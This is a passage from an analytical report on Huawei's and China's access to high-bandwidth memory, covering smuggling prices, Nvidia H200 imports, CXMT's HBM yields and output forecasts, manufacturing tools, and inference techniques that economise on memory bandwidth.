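The request is consistent with the 960DT's needs. If the chip has eight stacks, each must provide 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s to reach the announced 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s, which is HBM3E performance. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer yet made HBM in volume. The request doesn't prove that the old stockpile is gone, because HBM2E would be no use in a 960DT however much of it Huawei had left.

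The source of the memory in Huawei's current accelerators is also unclear. Huawei sells the memory under its own brand, and Downing notes that the company has not named a supplier. A teardown of the 950DT could show whether its memory dies are Chinese or Korean, as a teardown did for the earlier 910C.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix repeated that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. They may still face questions from Washington if their memory keeps turning up in Chinese accelerators. In a similar case, the US investigated TSMC in 2024 after its dies appeared in a Huawei product, then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China.

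None of this establishes how much memory gets through. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people who know Huawei's supply chain, but said that the full extent of the trade was unclear. Stan quotes the technology site TechRadar, which criticized the report for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Failure rates matter because many stacks are damaged before anyone can use them, so a count of the memory that crosses the border would overstate how much ends up in working accelerators.

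### What the black-market price implies about volume

The only estimate of volume comes from Epoch AI, which calls it "highly uncertain and speculative". It starts with the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish, treats any revenue above a normal level as sales of restricted HBM, and converts that revenue into memory at $15 per GB. It then assigns 80% of this memory to Huawei. The result for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 of the 96 GB 950DT accelerators. These would contain 320,000 stacks, about 2.5% of the number China bought before the ban, although each stack holds 50% more memory.

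The conversion price has a large effect on the answer. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit, which had sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier, now cost about $4,000. If a unit is one stack, the price per gigabyte depends on its height:

$4,000 ÷ 24 GB ≈ $167 per GB for a stack of eight dies;

$4,000 ÷ 36 GB ≈ $111 per GB for a stack of twelve.

These prices are seven to eleven times the $15 per GB that Epoch AI assumes. At that rate, the two stacks would cost $360 and $540, close to the 2025 prices the broker remembered. The assumption looks much too low for late 2026.

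At a higher price, the same revenue represents less memory. If CoAsia and Faraday had sold all of the 2026 memory at the broker's price, Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 accelerators would fall to between 7,000 and 11,000. That correction is almost certainly too large, because the broker's price is what a buyer in China pays at the end of the chain, after several people have taken a profit and covered the cost of broken stacks. A distributor at the start would receive far less. The price also rose during the year, so earlier sales would have been cheaper. If the distributor's average price were $30 per GB, the estimate would be 40,000 accelerators.

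Rising prices can also distort this method's results by increasing a distributor's revenue even if it sells no more stacks. Epoch AI's approach would count that increase as smuggling, but it misses any memory smuggled through other companies. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory is HBM3 or HBM3E, while SemiAnalysis described the CoAsia shipments as HBM2E. This difference does not affect the 2025 estimate, because Epoch AI assigns that memory to the 910C, but it matters for 2026 because HBM2E would add no 950DTs.

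A roughly tenfold price rise in a year suggests that smuggling has fallen far short of demand, though the price is a poor guide to the volume smuggled. The worldwide shortage explains some of the increase, and the figure comes from one broker, who has a reason to overstate it. Still, buyers who could easily get HBM elsewhere would not pay anything near $4,000 a stack. At that price, the six to eight stacks in a typical AI chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000. The four in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the complete accelerator.

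At such prices, it is very hard to imagine Huawei smuggling enough HBM to transform its output. Epoch AI considers it implausible that Huawei would smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese manufacturers. It estimates that this would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, a price it meant to be cautious. At $111 to $167 per GB, the cost would be roughly $300 billion to $440 billion.

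### Memory inside Nvidia's accelerators

Operators can also get HBM legally by buying it inside a finished Nvidia accelerator. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H200 has 141 GB of HBM3E with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, 1.5 times that of a 910C.

Few Nvidia H200 chips had reached China by the middle of 2026, although the US had decided in January to consider sales case by case. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that, according to US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler, only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-approved allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

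By November, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese technology firms wanted the chips, but the government wanted to reduce the country's reliance on American technology. Later that month, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. By then, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

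The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in storage. It comes to $4,000 per chip, which is the black-market price of a single HBM3E stack and a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded most of those sales in another period or under another country, or the count may be too high. At $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which is much more consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. Those 80,000 chips would have as much memory bandwidth as 120,000 910Cs.

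If the 600,000 figure is right, though, the chips in Hong Kong have a combined memory bandwidth of about 2.9 million TB/s. That is more than three times what Huawei could get from the 280,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's remainder, and about 70% of what the entire stockpile of 13 million stacks could have provided at an 80% yield. Huawei struggles to find foreign HBM for its own accelerators largely because of American controls, but China's data centres could have had far more foreign HBM by the end of 2026 if Beijing had let them import the H200s.

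## CXMT and the production of high-bandwidth memory in China

Nvidia's H200s can add to the memory in China's data centres, but Huawei needs separate memory stacks to build its own accelerators. Huawei's stockpile is nearly gone and smuggled stacks cost thousands of dollars, so it increasingly depends on Chinese production. The fourth premise is that China cannot yet make enough of these stacks. Most of the evidence concerns ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which decided in late 2026 to start producing HBM3E even though at least 70% of its output was unusable.

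### How manufacturers make a stack

HBM starts out like any other DRAM and then goes through a series of steps that ordinary memory does not need:

1. The memory maker prints several hundred identical DRAM dies on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across.
2. It etches holes for the through-silicon vias and fills them with copper.
3. It touches every die with electrical probes and records which ones work. This test is called *wafer sort*.
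4. It glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds away the back until the silicon is only about 50 micrometres thick, which lets it expose the copper in the holes.
5. It cuts the wafer into separate dies and discards the ones that failed.
6. A bonding machine places the good dies one above another on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps.
7. The maker tests the finished stack and sends it to the plant that will package it with a processor.

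The first three steps are roughly the *front end* and the rest are the *back end*, though companies draw the line in different places. Companies commonly do the sixth step in one of two ways. They either press each die onto an insulating film with heat, or melt all the solder in a single pass and then fill the gaps with liquid resin. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) say in their SemiAnalysis report, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, that it is unclear which method CXMT uses.

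### How the losses multiply

The yields of successive stages multiply, so two mediocre stages make a poor process. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short article on a Hungarian hardware site, puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 30% in the front end and 70% in the back end, or about 20% overall. Suppose CXMT starts with 8,000 dies, enough for 1,000 stacks of eight:

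- 8,000 × 30% = 2,400 dies pass wafer sort.
- 2,400 ÷ 8 = 300 stacks go through assembly.
- 300 × 70% = 210 stacks work.

The article attributes its information to Reuters, but Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on October 28, confirms only the overall yield, which its two anonymous sources put at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Wang and colleagues provide better support for the split. In June, they modelled CXMT's eight-die HBM3 at 35% and 70%, or about 25% overall. This is an estimate for an earlier product, but it is close to the later figures.

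The yield of working stacks would be far lower without wafer sort, which tests dies before they are stacked. If CXMT stacked untested dies and only 30% were good, all eight dies would work in about one stack in 15,000.

Assembly yield falls as stacks get taller. If 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly and each added die carries the same risk, each die is added successfully about 95.6% of the time. A twelve-die stack would then survive 59% of the time, and overall yield would fall from 21% to 18%. The real drop is probably larger, because taller stacks are also more prone to overheating and warping.

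Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT, listing cracked dies, warping and faulty bonds among the problems. By their figures, however, front-end yield seems to matter more. Raising it from 35% to 70% would double the number of stacks from each wafer, while a perfect back-end yield would add only 43%.

HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary memory dies because they are larger and their memory cells have to perform better. CXMT has shown that it can raise yields with practice on ordinary memory, where its DDR5 yield reportedly rose from 50% to 80%, according to TrendForce. It will have to do the same for HBM.

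### CXMT's plans and its record

CXMT began in Hefei in 2016, and local government funds provided most of its initial money. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, from the Canadian-owned company that had bought them. It also hired engineers who had worked at Qimonda, American firms and Korean rivals. It lost money for almost a decade and made its first annual profit in 2025. By then it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

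CXMT's progress in HBM has been slower than the headlines suggested. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a DigiTimes report that the company had started mass production about two years early. The volume must have been very small, because Wang and colleagues estimate that even at the end of 2025, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and the company's filings attribute roughly 99% of that year's revenue to ordinary DRAM.

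CXMT next turned to HBM3. Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered samples to Huawei and its partners. The company was aiming for a launch in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, reported that CXMT had not placed any orders for mass production. An industry source said the schedule "keeps being pushed back" and that mass production in 2026 looked unlikely. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 reliably. They thought it might skip HBM3 because customers planning accelerators for 2027 would want faster memory.

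On August 31, 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to the article, two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand output. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this stage *risk production*, in which a manufacturer starts making wafers before it has finished proving the process and accepts that it may have to scrap them. None of the three companies has confirmed the report, and The Investor, a Korean business site, notes that CXMT has not said whether any customer has approved the memory.

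Two months later, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production by about the end of the year despite poor yields. A memory maker would normally wait until it could make the product more cheaply, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough advanced memory to increase their output. The company has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, one with changes meant to improve yield. One source still expected it to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

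EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that CXMT was making HBM3E in early December. Because this production was limited, the report is compatible with Downing's finding, less than two weeks earlier, that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume.

### Speed and distance from the Korean makers

One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests. If the source meant bandwidth, CXMT's memory runs below about 1,020 GB/s per stack, the midpoint between standard HBM3 (819 GB/s) and HBM3E (about 1,228 GB/s).

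Huawei's 950DT needs about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks. With stacks at the HBM3 maximum, it would have 3.3 TB/s, 18% less than the specified 4 TB/s. That would still be about as much bandwidth as an H100 has, and enough for a useful decode chip. The finding rests on one anonymous description of early samples, and later versions may be faster.

CXMT is about two years behind SK Hynix by product name, since SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, but closer to four years behind by speed, since HBM3 dates from 2022. People familiar with CXMT told The Information that it was three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Investor. Samsung and SK Hynix have since moved on to HBM4, and by June 2026 both had sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E.

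CXMT trails SK Hynix in volume. SK Hynix gets roughly three times as many working stacks from the same number of dies, and it has been producing HBM at scale for a decade. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research told The Investor that CXMT's HBM is "unproven at scale".

### Three forecasts for 2026

The main public forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of more than four.

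| Forecast | Output in 2026 | Accelerators supplied | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | about 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | CXMT only; slow conversion of ordinary DRAM lines |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 7 million "dies" | about 600,000 | All Chinese makers; mainly HBM3; eight stacks per accelerator; 70% packaging yield |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 1.55 million stacks (calculated) | 240,000 950DTs for Huawei | CXMT and XMC; output rises steeply late in the year; five months from wafer to accelerator |

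Grunewald and Akula say "dies", but their arithmetic works only if they mean stacks:

7 million stacks ÷ 8 × 70% ≈ 610,000 accelerators.

If these were single dies, they would make only 875,000 stacks of eight, enough for about 77,000 accelerators. The word "dies" could easily mislead readers into thinking the figure is smaller than Patel and colleagues' 2 million stacks.

Patel and colleagues' range is slightly high, because two million stacks would supply 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each only if the packaging plant ruined no stacks.

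Epoch AI gives its result in accelerators, so the number of stacks must be calculated from its assumptions. At four stacks each and the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI uses for the stockpile, 240,000 950DTs would require 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT would therefore make about 1.4 million stacks and XMC about 140,000.

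### From wafers to stacks

Epoch AI bases its forecast on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM. Wang and colleagues put the number at 5,000 at the end of 2025, nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

To turn these into stacks, one needs the number of dies on a wafer. CXMT has not published the size of its HBM die, but SK Hynix's stacks before HBM4 covered 110 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 580 whole dies of that size. At the reported yields, each wafer then gives:

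580 × 30% ÷ 8 × 70% ≈ 15 stacks.

The next table applies this to each allocation, assuming CXMT maintained that allocation for a year. The last column uses SK Hynix's reported yield of 70%.

| Wafers a month | Stacks a year at 21% yield | Stacks a year at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 30,000 | 5.5 million | 18.3 million |
| 55,000 | 10.0 million | 33.5 million |
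| 100,000 | 18.3 million | 60.9 million |

At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT could get as much HBM from 30,000 wafers a month as it would from 100,000 at its present yield. CXMT's older manufacturing process may well make its die larger, which would lower all of these figures.

The 5.5 million stacks in the second row represent a full year at 30,000 wafers a month. CXMT was supposed to reach that rate only at the end of 2026, so the figure is not a forecast for that year. Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between starting a wafer and completing an accelerator, so accelerators completed in 2026 depend on wafers started from August 2025 to July 2026. If the allocation rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, CXMT started about 110,000 wafers in that period, enough for 1.7 million stacks. Epoch AI's result implies a similar number, 1.4 million.

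Grunewald and Akula's estimate of 7 million is much harder to reach. At the same yield, CXMT would need about 38,000 wafers a month for the entire year, more than SemiAnalysis expects it to have at the end of the year. Grunewald and Akula called their estimate highly uncertain and published it before CXMT's trouble with HBM3 was widely known.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that even the two lower forecasts were too high, at least for memory that a 950DT can use. CXMT had not stabilised its HBM3 by June, was making only small quantities of HBM3E from August, and had still not begun "limited production" in late October. Memory from wafers it started in November will mostly go into accelerators in 2027. CXMT could have made more HBM2 than anyone has reported, but at 307 GB/s and 8 GB per stack, HBM2 is too slow and too small even for a 910C. The company has not published its output, so the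 size of the shortfall is unknown.

If CXMT keeps to SemiAnalysis's schedule, the same method gives about 5.9 million stacks for accelerators finished in 2027, even with no improvement in yield. A six-month delay would cut this to about 3.6 million. Either would be several times the 2026 supply, but well short of the 13 million stacks China bought before the export ban.

Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much wafer capacity for HBM by 2030 as at the end of 2026. Analysts expect CXMT's total capacity to triple by then, and Epoch AI thinks HBM's share of it could grow from 9% to more than 30%.

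### The price of ordinary DRAM

CXMT could make far more HBM by converting lines that now produce DDR5 and LPDDR, but it would have to give up very profitable business. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, so 30,000 for HBM would be less than 9% of the total.

Rising prices for ordinary DRAM lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, even though its DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also yields more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues conclude that prioritizing ordinary DRAM makes commercial sense for CXMT for now.

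CXMT's first-quarter revenue was $7.3 billion, or roughly $9,200 per wafer at about 265,000 wafers a month. If an HBM wafer yields 15 working stacks, CXMT would have to charge about $600 per stack to match that revenue per wafer, before covering the cost of the extra stacking and testing. If DRAM prices have doubled since the first quarter, it would have to charge about $1,200.

Both figures are far below the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled HBM3E. CXMT would not get that much, since its memory is slower and large customers such as Huawei negotiate long contracts. But the shortage has raised prices so much that HBM may no longer be the worse business, even at a yield of 21%. That would help explain why CXMT decided to start production before fixing its yields.

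CXMT's formal plans still favour ordinary memory. According to Wang and colleagues, the prospectus for its stock market listing describes 29.5 billion yuan of spending on production lines and DRAM research but does not mention HBM. The Investor reports that the listing in July raised almost twice that amount, 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), so a lack of money is unlikely to be holding HBM back.

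The government may also override commercial considerations. State investment funds together own more than 30% of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues account for political pressure in their forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028. Alibaba also has an interest, since it owns nearly 4% of the company and its chip unit tests the memory.

### Tools for making HBM

CXMT depends heavily on foreign machines, most of which it already has or can still get. It prints circuits with ASML's immersion lithography machines, and Grunewald and Akula list Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research among its other suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that in 2024 CXMT expected to be put on the Entity List and bought years' worth of tools in advance.

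Back-end equipment is the easiest for CXMT to obtain. According to Epoch AI's survey of the equipment, machines for cutting wafers, gluing them to carriers and bonding dies are mostly outside US controls. Restrictions on advanced bonding machines from Hanmi, a Korean firm, have had little effect because older machines can do the same work more slowly. American tools for etching the vertical connections are restricted, but CXMT can buy from Japanese suppliers.

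China also has a strong packaging industry. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, two of its largest packaging companies, are building capacity to form the vertical connections and stack CXMT's dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this work themselves. Patel and colleagues conclude that controls aimed only at CXMT would miss much of the process, because CXMT can hand restricted steps to other firms.

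Chinese toolmakers are starting to offer replacements. In March 2026, Naura unveiled a machine for hybrid bonding, the copper-to-copper method, and Hwatsing makes the polishing machines that prepare surfaces for it. China is also buying foreign bonding machines. Its share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal, and some of the machines are surely for processors rather than memory.

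Front-end tools are the bigger problem, and CXMT also loses most of its dies at the front end. Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment is one reason its yields trail its rivals'. CXMT can move to its next DRAM process without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, which China cannot buy. Micron did the same at that stage, but the work is harder without EUV.

According to one estimate that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT has enough machines in stock to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will have trouble both raising output and moving to newer generations. The forecast rise from 55,000 to 100,000 wafers a month comes just after that, so it depends on continued imports of machines, mainly from Japan and the Netherlands, or on Chinese tools not yet proven in mass production.

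### XMC, SwaySure and other makers

No other Chinese company is known to be close to CXMT in HBM production. Wccftech's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* reports that XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, has disclosed a line for 3,000 wafers a month and works with Huawei, JCET and Tongfu. At CXMT's yields, that line running at full capacity would produce about 46,000 stacks a month, enough for about 9,000 950DTs after packaging losses. XMC has less experience with DRAM, so its yields could be lower.

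JCET has designed an HBM3E stack with a target bandwidth of 960 GB/s. But according to Wccftech, the company cannot make the DRAM dies. The design therefore does not add to supply unless a memory maker adopts it.

SwaySure, a state-backed company in Shenzhen, could matter more in the long run. Analysts cited in *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* say it is building a DRAM plant with Huawei and the city government, with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. That would be 40% of the capacity Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have at the end of 2026. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* describes the project as a bid by Huawei to secure its own HBM. Nobody has independently confirmed the plans, and Huawei denies running a network of state-backed factories. Even if the reports are accurate, a new DRAM maker would first have to learn to make ordinary memory well,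 which took CXMT years.

### Who makes Huawei's HiZQ memory

The 950DT uses memory called HiZQ 2.0, according to TrendForce, while the 950PR uses a slower kind called HiBL. Huawei has not named the supplier of HiZQ 2.0. Grunewald and Akula mention CXMT, or Huawei itself working with partners, as possible main manufacturers. HiZQ could be a standard product under Huawei's label or a custom design. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the JEDEC standards, which could make up for some of CXMT's disadvantage in bandwidth.

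The specifications fit a Chinese supplier fairly well. Huawei likely builds the 96 GB version of the 950DT with four stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, and CXMT has been trying to make eight-die stacks. Epoch AI points out that this version is probably not a 144 GB version with one faulty stack, because that would leave 108 GB and only 3 TB/s.

The timing fits less well. The first 950DT cluster began operating in mid-November 2026. If turning a wafer into an accelerator takes five months, the maker must have started those wafers by June, when CXMT was still struggling with HBM3 and had not begun making HBM3E. The memory in the first 950DTs may therefore have come from a small run of CXMT's HBM3, from another Chinese maker or from Korea. Eight-die stacks of Korean HBM3E would match the specifications just as well.

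### Huawei's design with 4,096 connections

Huawei is also working on a new kind of stack, which it will present in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design meeting. CXMT will present memory research there too, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, describes Huawei's stack as a custom HBM with five layers joined by hybrid bonding and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4.

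More connections allow each one to run more slowly. With 4,096 connections, a stack could match standard HBM4's 2,048 GB/s at 4 gigabits per second per connection, half the usual rate. It could supply the 1,000 GB/s that a 950DT needs from each stack at about 2 gigabits per second. This suits China, which has access to good bonding machines but whose memory makers struggle to reach high speeds. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its flash memory.

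Huawei's design bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up. A maker that stacks separate dies can leave out the bad ones, but wafer-on-wafer bonding joins every die to whatever lies above and below it. If all five layers are memory and 90% of the dies are good, 59% of the stacks will have no bad die. At the 30% front-end yield reported for CXMT's HBM3E, only about one stack in 400 would have none. Spare circuits can make some of the defective stacks usable, but the design still needs a much more reliable DRAM process than CXMT appears to have for HBM.

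A five-layer stack would also hold less data, at most 15 GB with the 3 GB dies used in standard HBM3E, compared with 36 GB for a twelve-die stack. Four five-layer stacks would give an accelerator 60 GB, less than the 70 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter example. Huawei could use more stacks, denser dies or several five-layer blocks on top of one another, but each option would add cost or difficulty.

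TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says it is unclear how close the technology is to commercial production. Huawei has been asking buyers of the 960DT, due in early 2027, to find Korean memory, which suggests that production is not close.

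## Ways of serving models with less high-bandwidth memory

While Chinese factories struggle to make HBM, operators can try to generate more tokens with each stack. The fifth premise is that such methods do not save enough HBM to end the shortage. Patel and colleagues went further in September 2025, writing that slower memory, such as LPDDR or the GDDR in graphics cards, was "not suitable" for the leading models or "for large scale inference deployments". That same year, Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR, an accelerator that probably uses this kind of memory.

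### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Because prefill needs much less memory bandwidth than decode, an operator can run the two on different chips and give fast memory only to decode. In the system that Zuo and colleagues built for DeepSeek-R1, a request goes through four steps:

1. The scheduler on the decode side reserves memory for the request's KV cache and picks a lightly loaded prefill machine.
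2. The prefill machine runs the whole prompt through the model, which produces the cache and the first token of the answer.
3. The cache goes over the network to the decode machine.
4. The decode machine adds the request to its batch and generates the remaining tokens.

Both machines hold the model's weights, so the cache is the only large item to hand over, and it crosses the network once per request. Zuo and colleagues give about 25 GB/s as a typical speed between servers. At that speed, the hand-over takes:

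| Request | Size of cache | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 4,096 tokens | 288 MB | 12 ms |
| 70-billion-parameter example, 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 430 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 98,440 tokens | 88 MB | 4 ms |

Even the 430 milliseconds is less than a tenth of the 4.6 seconds a 950DT would need to process the same prompt. Zuo and colleagues also send caches over a different network from the one linking the decode chips, so a new long prompt does not slow down users who are already receiving answers. Other operators can copy the general method, since vLLM publishes a guide to separating the two stages on Ascend chips with Mooncake, the serving platform for Moonshot AI's Kimi.

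Prefill makes little use of fast memory because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Zuo and colleagues ran such multiplications in 8-bit precision on one of the 910C's two dies and reached 77% to 83% of its peak compute with only 195 to 327 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at most about a fifth of the die's 1.6 TB/s. A 950PR has the same memory bandwidth as that die and somewhat more compute, so its memory should easily be fast enough for prefill.

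How much HBM this saves depends on the workload. The next table again uses the 70-billion-parameter model on a 950DT, with 32 requests in the decode batch. The last column shows how many times more requests the same 950DTs could serve if other chips took over prefill.

| Workload | Prefill | Decode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt, 200-token answer | 0.14 s | 0.11 s | 2.3 times |
| 1,000-token prompt, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer | 0.14 s | 2.7 s | 1.05 times |
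| Agent turn: 20,000 tokens of context, 2,000 of them new; 500 of output | 0.28 s | 0.52 s | 1.5 times |
| The same agent turn with no stored cache | 2.8 s | 0.52 s | 6.4 times |

A reasoning model gains almost nothing from separate prefill chips, because nearly all its work is decode. For agents, the benefit overlaps with that of storing caches. With neither method, the agent turn takes 3.3 seconds of a 950DT's time. Storing the cache cuts this to 0.8 seconds, and separate prefill chips cut it to 0.52 seconds whether or not the operator stores anything. An operator that already reuses most of its caches therefore gains less from buying prefill chips.

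### The Ascend 950PR and its HiBL memory

Huawei designed separate Ascend 950 chips for prefill and decode. The 950PR handles prefill with HiBL memory, and the 950DT handles decode with the faster HiZQ memory. How much HBM this design saves depends on what kind of memory HiBL is.

Huawei calls both memories "proprietary HBMs". Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, partly because the memory in the purported photograph sits too far from the compute dies. The timing also suggests something like LPDDR, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

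A chip can reach the 950PR's bandwidth without HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses GDDR7 and has the same 1.6 TB/s and the same 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Matching that bandwidth with standard LPDDR5 would take about 31 modules of 51 GB/s each, with roughly 2,000 data connections in total. That is a very wide connection for ordinary memory, so a custom part is more likely than an off-the-shelf one. Epoch AI also suggests that CXMT may have designed a special or hybrid memory for Huawei that follows no published standard.

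The evidence that HiBL is LPDDR is good but circumstantial, and the photograph may not be genuine. A teardown would settle the question. If HiBL turned out to be real HBM, each 950PR would use the same scarce production capacity as the 950DT, and much of the saving would disappear.

The 950 can also read as little as 128 bytes of memory at a time, whereas earlier Ascends fetched at least 512. Huawei says this is essential for reading scattered data, which sparse attention has to do because the tokens it selects may be far apart. An entry in V4.1-Flash's cache takes up 288 bytes. To read one isolated entry, earlier Ascends had to fetch 512 bytes, while the 950 can fetch 384, so the same memory bandwidth delivers a third more of these entries.

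### Pooling the bandwidth of many chips

An operator whose chips have slow memory can also spread a model over more of them, so that each chip has less to read. CloudMatrix384 does this on a large scale, connecting 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks through a network called Unified Bus. Any accelerator can reach any other at nearly full speed, and Zuo and colleagues put the loss of bandwidth between servers at under 3%.

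The R1 test used 256 of the accelerators, with 96 for prefill, in six groups of 16, and 160 for decode. The decode group has 320 dies, and each die holds one expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. In each layer, 256 dies hold the model's different experts, 32 hold spare copies of popular ones, and 32 hold copies of the *shared expert*, which processes every token.

R1's 671 GB of weights would just fit on six 910Cs, which would take 35 milliseconds to read them all. In the group of 160, each die holds at most 2.6 GB of expert weights, which it can read in about 1.6 milliseconds.

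Pooling also leaves more memory for users. Twenty separate servers with eight 910Cs each would need twenty copies of R1, each filling two-thirds of its server's 1,024 GB. The pooled group keeps one set of experts plus the spares, although every die still stores its own copy of the much smaller attention weights. Pooling therefore makes old, slow HBM more useful but does not replace it, since the 160 accelerators in the decode group still contain 1,280 stacks.

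Zuo and colleagues set different limits on the average time per output token and recorded how much each accelerator could produce:

| Limit per token | Prompt and output, tokens | Requests per accelerator | Speed for each user, tokens/s | Output per accelerator, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 and 1,024 | 128 | 21 | 2,733 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 and 256 | 112 | 21 | 2,360 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
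| 30 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 8 | 67 | 538 |

Generating each user's text about three times as fast reduces an accelerator's total output by 72%, because the accelerator serves fewer requests each time it reads the model's weights.

The decode results use multi-token prediction and assume that the guessed token is right 70% of the time. At a batch size of 96, checking the guess made each step 44% longer but yielded an average of 1.7 tokens instead of one, a net gain of about 18% in tokens per second. Real users' text may be easier or harder to guess.

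During prefill, each accelerator processed 5,655 tokens a second. Zuo and colleagues' headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the experts.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Zuo and colleagues call their system more efficient than Nvidia's chips because it produces more tokens per unit of peak compute. In decode, the 910C produced 1.29 tokens a second per TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second). The H100 produced 1.10 with SGLang, an open-source serving program, and the H800 produced 1.17 with DeepSeek's own software in a published test.

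Because this work depends so heavily on memory, the chips are better compared by throughput per unit of memory bandwidth than per unit of compute. The 910C produced 607 tokens a second per TB/s and the H100 produced 648, so Huawei's lead per unit of compute disappears on this measure. The H100 also produced more in total, at 2,172 tokens a second against 1,943, although it ran a larger batch and took slightly longer per token.

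The comparison leaves out electricity and cost, and it stops at the H100 generation. Software can also matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of Nvidia's much newer GB300 in which one serving program produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip as another. Still, the Huawei results show that a large group of chips with HBM2E can run a leading model of early 2025 at a useful speed.

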